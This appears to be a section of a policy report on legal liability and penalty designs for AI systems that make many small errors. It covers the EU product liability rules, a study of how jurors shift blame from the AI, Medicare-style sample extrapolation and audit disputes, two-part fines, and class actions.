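The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, puts more of the cost on developers. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person must show the product was defective but not that its maker was careless. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people, but not for their financial losses. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan, which makes the client bear any losses its AI agent causes.

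Under these rules, a patient injured by a wrong dose might have a claim against the company that supplied the clinic's AI system, but a patient who wasted a trip because of a wrong date would not. The directive therefore excludes many of the small errors that make per-error penalties attractive. It also provides compensation without a multiplier, so developers will pay too little for injuries that victims seldom trace to the AI.

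A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to claim for a wider range of harm by presuming that the AI's operator was at fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases according to how much each was to blame. A Rhode Island bill would make the developer pay when an AI system does something that would be wrongful if a person did it, provided that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. Weil (2025), who helped design the bill, argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that someone should be liable when an AI system wrongfully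 harms innocent people.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. These tests can assign liability to different parties. For example, a small clinic may be the only party able to compare a dose with the patient's file, while the developer is the only one able to pay for a serious injury.

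### When jurors blame the machine

An American jury may have to divide fault by percentage, but it can't assign a share to an AI system, which has no legal personality and no money. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested what happens to the blame people would otherwise put on the AI. They gave each of 199 people recruited online two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, such as lost data or a leaked manuscript. Participants divided fault among the victim, the company supplying the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

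In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one story. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), participants later moved at least some of that blame to the victim or the user instead of the supplier. One participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the supplier, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the supplier and 45% for the user. If the law reduced compensation by the victim's share of fault, this victim would recover 75% of the loss instead of 90%.

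The 73% figure is based on the assumption that the supplier should receive all the AI's blame. It would also be reasonable to increase everyone's share in proportion. By that measure, the victim or user received extra blame in 27% of answers.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested legal cut-offs, such as a rule that a victim who is at least half to blame gets nothing. After participants learned about such a rule, 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that heard only about rules without cut-offs. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, though together they showed a small shift in the victim's favour.

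The researchers propose making careless suppliers and users jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full award from either. The EU directive already does this when more than one company is liable under it. Joint liability would help the victim when the user has no money, but not when jurors shift blame from the AI to the victim.

Participants in the study decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, and most small AI errors would never reach a jury. But if jurors do shift some of the AI's blame to victims, then developers and deployers together will pay for less than the full harm, even when a victim can prove the error.

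## Which penalty designs suit systems that make many small errors?

Few people will sue over a $100 loss, because a claim usually takes more time and money than it could recover. Counting every error is also too expensive. If comparing one letter with the patient's file takes $5 of an auditor's time, auditing all 10,000 outputs in the running example would cost $50,000, but the 200 errors in an unchecked batch do only $20,000 of harm. A penalty for small errors therefore needs either a cheaper way to count them or a way to share the cost of proving them.

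### Charging for an estimated number of errors

After the deployer releases its 10,000 outputs, an auditor can check a random sample of 200. If four are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, which implies 200 errors in the full batch. At a penalty of $100 per error, the deployer owes $20,000.

This charge needs no separate multiplier for undiscovered errors, because every output could have been in the sample. Each escaped error has a 2% chance of being sampled, in which case it counts as 50 errors and adds $5,000 to the bill. The deployer therefore pays an average of $100 per escaped error, which equals the harm, so the deployer does two rounds of checking. If the auditor visited only one batch in five, the charge would have to be five times as large.

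An error rate estimated from 200 outputs is rough. If four are wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. A larger sample narrows the interval but takes more work to check.

| Outputs in the sample | Cost of the audit | Range for the true error rate, if 2% of the sample is wrong | Harm at each end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $1,000 | 0.5% to 5% | $5,500 to $50,000 |
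| 1,000 | $5,000 | 1.2% to 3.1% | $12,000 to $31,000 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | exactly 2% | $20,000 |

The average bill is the same for any sample size, so a deployer indifferent to risk would check equally carefully under all three. But the actual bill depends more on luck when the sample is small. A deployer that does two rounds of checking lets 50 errors through and owes $5,000 on average. With a sample of 200, it has a 37% chance of owing nothing and a 26% chance of owing at least $10,000.

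A clinic can't reduce this charge by sending more error-free reminders, because the charge depends on the estimated number of errors rather than the error rate. The charge also doesn't discourage the clinic from looking for its own errors, because the auditor's random draw sets the chance of discovery and the clinic's own error records can't raise it.

The clinic would gain by keeping its worst letters off the list the auditor samples from. The auditor therefore needs to get that list from another source, such as the developer's logs, and should count any letter without records as an error.

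### How Medicare bills from a sample

Medicare has used sampling for decades to recover money from doctors, home health companies and other providers. A contractor reviews a random sample of a provider's claims and scales up the overpayment it finds to cover all of them, which is called *extrapolation*. In *Maxmed Healthcare, Inc. v. Burwell* (W.D. Tex., 2016), a contractor reviewed 40 claims from a San Antonio company and rejected 39, and Medicare then demanded $773,967.

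According to *Extrapolation*, a guide from the Medicare contractor Noridian, Medicare's manual recommends charging only the lower bound of a 90% confidence interval. This protects providers from an unlucky sample, but it weakens the incentive to check. In the 10,000-output example, four errors in a sample of 200 would lead to a charge of about $6,900 instead of $20,000. On average across possible samples, the deployer would pay about $7,400 with no checking, $2,500 after one round and $800 after two. The second round costs $4,000 and saves only $1,700, so the deployer would stop after one. Charging $300 per estimated error instead of $100 would make the second round worthwhile again.

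Congress has also limited when contractors may extrapolate. The law, quoted in *Gentiva Healthcare Corporation v. Sebelius*, requires either a "sustained or high level of payment error" or documentation that educating the provider failed to correct the problem. If neither condition is met, the provider repays only the errors found in the sample. In the 10,000-output example, that would be four errors, or $400. An error rate of 2% might never count as high, so a similar rule in an AI law could exempt from extrapolation the frequent small errors that sampling is good at measuring.

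Scaling up a sample also scales up the auditor's mistakes. If an auditor wrongly marks one output in 200 as an error, the deployer owes another $5,000, which doubles the average bill after two rounds of checking. Discoveries in Health Policy (2023), a blog by someone involved in such disputes, describes a case in which the error rate started at about 50% and ended at 5%. Medicare still extrapolated, because the initial rate was high enough to allow it. Ahuja found a wrong answer in the key used to score AI models on document work. Two models had been marked wrong for giving the right answer, and every automated check had missed the mistake.

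The best protection is to let the deployer contest each error in the sample before the count is scaled up. If the sample contains four errors, the deployer has four to contest instead of 200. Medicare providers can also challenge the sampling itself, though not always successfully. In a decision published by HHS, the US health department, the Medicare Appeals Council reinstated a sampling method that an administrative judge had thrown out.

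According to ICD10monitor's *Extrapolation*, a provider that discovers an overpayment on its own must calculate the full amount for the period the law covers, and may extrapolate to do so. Finding one error can therefore mean having to repay money for many, which gives providers a reason not to check for errors.

### The dispute over private Medicare plans

The largest dispute over extrapolation concerns Medicare Advantage, whose plans are run by private insurers that the government pays more for sicker members. CMS audits a sample of members to see whether medical records support the diagnoses the insurer reported. It used to recover only the overpayments for people in the sample. In 2010 it announced that it would extrapolate to everyone covered by the same contract, according to *Humana Inc. v. Becerra*.

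In an example from Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*, an insurer receives $1 billion and 5% of the sampled diagnoses lack support, so CMS would recover $50 million by extrapolating. Suppose the contract covers 100,000 people at $10,000 each and CMS samples 200 of them. Without extrapolation, CMS would recover $100,000, or 0.2% of the overpayment, and the insurer would have almost no financial reason to check its codes.

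The choice made a large difference in an audit of a Humana contract in Louisiana. According to WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025), the federal health department's inspector general found more than $550,000 in overpayments in the sample and estimated more than $10 million across the contract for 2017 and 2018. The inspector general recommended recovering about half of the estimated total, because CMS's 2023 rule on these audits did not allow extrapolation for years before 2018.

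A federal judge in Texas vacated that rule on 25 September 2025, after Humana sued. Health Management Associates' *Tending the Embers Staying Ready for Medicare Advantage RADV Audits* explains that the judge held that CMS had not followed the required procedure, but did not find extrapolation illegal. The government appealed, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for Appellants* (2026) argues that an agency must give notice of a rule's provisions but need not give separate notice of all the reasoning behind them.

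The insurers also object to the substance of the rule, because CMS sets its payment rates using traditional Medicare diagnoses that nobody has checked against medical records, but then requires insurers' diagnoses to pass that check. The government replies that the audits exist only to recover payments for undocumented diagnoses, so any unfairness in the rates is a separate matter.

A regulator of AI could face the same objection. In the earlier example, staff who wrote letters by hand made 250 errors in 10,000, while the AI made 200. If patients reported only one staff error in ten, the staff error rate would appear to be 0.25%. The audited AI system, at 2%, would look eight times worse, although it was slightly better. Charging for every estimated error avoids this problem because the regulator doesn't have to set an allowed rate based on human work.

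The audits have continued without a settled rule. CMS's *Update Status MA RADV Audits* (2026) set samples of 35 to 200 members per contract. In March, CMS had not decided whether to extrapolate in its audits for payment year 2020, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions*. The litigation was still under way in October, when Analysis Group (2026), an economic consultancy, warned that extrapolating from a small sample might magnify even minor statistical errors.

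On 16 November CMS proposed changes to the audits and estimated that they could bring in about $9 billion for each year of payments. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). An estimate that large suggests CMS hopes to extrapolate from its samples, because a few hundred people per contract could hardly account for $9 billion in errors.

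### Grave errors and small deployers

A random sample is a poor way to catch rare, serious errors. Suppose 10,000 letters contain 99 errors that do $10 of harm each and one wrong dose that does $10,000. A sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including the wrong dose. If it does, the auditor multiplies $10,000 by 50 and bills the clinic $500,000.

An auditor can reduce this problem by sampling the riskiest letters more heavily. If 500 of the letters mention a dose, the auditor could read 250 of those as a separate sample. The auditor would then have a 50% chance of finding the wrong dose, and the charge for it would be $20,000. The average charge is $10,000 either way, but the clinic is much more likely to be able to pay the smaller bill.

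Charging more for grave errors also requires sorting errors by type, and deployers will argue over the categories. The food assistance programme avoids most of this by weighting errors by dollar value. Errors in letters have no such natural scale, so a regulator would need a few broad categories.

The food assistance audits also show how sampling can catch omissions. Chohlas-Wood describes state auditors who re-examine the file, interview the household again and collect new information. This lets them find income that an applicant never mentioned. If a similar review of an AI letter cost $20, reviewing all 10,000 letters would cost $200,000, but reviewing a sample of 200 would cost $4,000.

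For small deployers, auditing even a sample of outputs can cost more than it saves. With 1,000 outputs, two rounds of checking save $700 by cutting the combined cost of checking and harm from $2,000 to $1,300, but an audit of 200 outputs costs $1,000. The regulator could instead audit one small deployer in ten, chosen at random, and charge ten times as much per estimated error. This would preserve the incentive to check and lower the average audit cost to $100 per deployer. But each error found in the sample would add $5,000 to the bill, which many small deployers would find unfair and some could not pay.

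### Adding a fine for having no working checks

A *two-part penalty* combines a per-error charge with a conduct-based fine for having no working checks. The per-error charge gives deployers a reason to do more than pass an inspection, and it discourages letters that are not worth their full cost. The total charge rises or falls if a new model makes more or fewer errors. The fine is for deployers that can't pay for their errors, don't expect to make any, or make errors that auditors struggle to recognise.

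Suppose a firm with $50,000 in assets uses an AI system with a 2% chance of a defect that ruins a whole batch and does $1 million of harm, and a $4,000 check would always find the defect. The check prevents an average of $20,000 in harm but saves the firm only $1,000 in expected penalties, because the firm can't lose more than it owns. With a 10% chance of inspection, a fine of a little over $30,000 for skipping the check would make checking the less expensive choice, and the firm could afford to pay the fine.

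The two parts may seem to punish the same failure twice. But a deployer with working checks never owes the fine, so the fine doesn't make careful work more expensive. The harder problem is to define working checks without prescribing a procedure that soon becomes outdated. Planting errors and counting how many the staff catch is one way to test them. Ahuja proposes four tests for the AI tool itself:

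- At least 99% of the items in its output are correct across every case and every repeated run.
- The same input gives the same output each time.
- At least 95% of the passages it cites appear in the source document.
- Its stated confidence is a reasonable guide to which answers are right.

Of the 72 combinations of task, model and set-up that Ahuja tried, 57 produced one perfect result on one case, roughly what a sales demonstration involves. Only 32 passed every test that applied. A rule that accepted a demonstration as proof would therefore have allowed 25 combinations that failed fuller testing. Ahuja presents the thresholds for passing as one practitioner's judgement rather than a standard. A regulator could run such tests once for a tool that hundreds of small clinics use, which would cost far less than inspecting each clinic.

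### Lawsuits that combine small losses

Victims can share the cost of a lawsuit by bringing a grouped claim, such as an American class action. This works best when one defect has harmed many people in the same way. If an AI system makes 200 errors of $100 at each of 1,000 clinics, the losses come to $20 million, enough to pay for lawyers and expert witnesses. A single clinic's losses come to $20,000. A lawyer taking a third would earn less than $7,000 and would have to prove different kinds of error, such as a wrong date for one patient and a missing test result for another.

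Grouped claims can also deter too little or too much. If only one victim in ten asks for a share of a settlement and the rest of the money goes back to the deployer, a $100 error costs the deployer an average of $10 in compensation. The deployer would pay the full $100 if unclaimed money went to a charity or a public fund. Where the law sets a fixed sum far above the loss, the total can become enormous, as with the $925 million award for unlawful calls. A court can limit compensation to the estimated harm, which also makes a constitutional challenge less likely to succeed.

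A public agency can act without waiting for victims to notice their losses or agree to sue. It can sample outputs itself, and the charges may cover the cost of the audit. In the 10,000-output example, an audit costs $1,000 and brings in an average of $5,000 from a deployer that does two rounds of checking. If the agency kept the money, it would gain by counting doubtful cases as errors, so the charges should go to the treasury or to victims.

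Agencies also have limited budgets and often settle for round sums that barely increase with the number of errors. The US Federal Trade Commission's penalties around 1980 had much the same weakness. A published formula that charges the deployer a set amount for each estimated error would leave agencies less room to settle for such sums.

### Choosing between the designs

A charge on the measured error rate is probably the best choice for a large deployer whose records show what each output should have said. It gives nearly the same incentive as an ideal per-error penalty, and the regulator doesn't have to guess how many errors go unnoticed. A fine for missing checks is worth adding where deployers have few assets or omissions are the main danger. Grouped claims work better for defects in a widely used model, which an auditor visiting one deployer at a time might not recognise.

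| Design | Incentive to prevent one more error | Information needed | Cost to run | Small deployers | Risk of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | Almost none when many errors remain | Proof of one error | Low | Can work well if errors are few | Strong reason to hide the first error |
| Per-error penalty based on complaints | Equal to the harm if the multiplier is right | Harm and chance of discovery | Rises with the number of complaints | May be unable to pay | Discourages audits and warnings |
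| Charge on a measured error rate | Equal to the harm | Harm, full list of outputs, correct answers | Moderate | Costly to audit, so only a few at a time | Missing outputs and altered records |
| Measured rate with higher charges for grave errors | Matches the harm of each type | Also the harm by type | Higher, with extra samples | A single grave error may bankrupt them | Grave errors described as trivial |
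| Two-part penalty | Equal to the harm, plus a reason to have working checks | Also a test of the checks | Highest | Fine can fit what they can pay | Sham checking |
| Grouped claim | Close to the harm if every victim is paid | A shared cause and a list of victims | High legal costs | Rarely worth suing | Strong reason to hide a shared defect |
| Agency lawsuit | Depends on how the agency sets the total | Evidence of errors across the batch | Limited by the agency's budget | Agency may ignore them | Lower if the agency takes its own samples |
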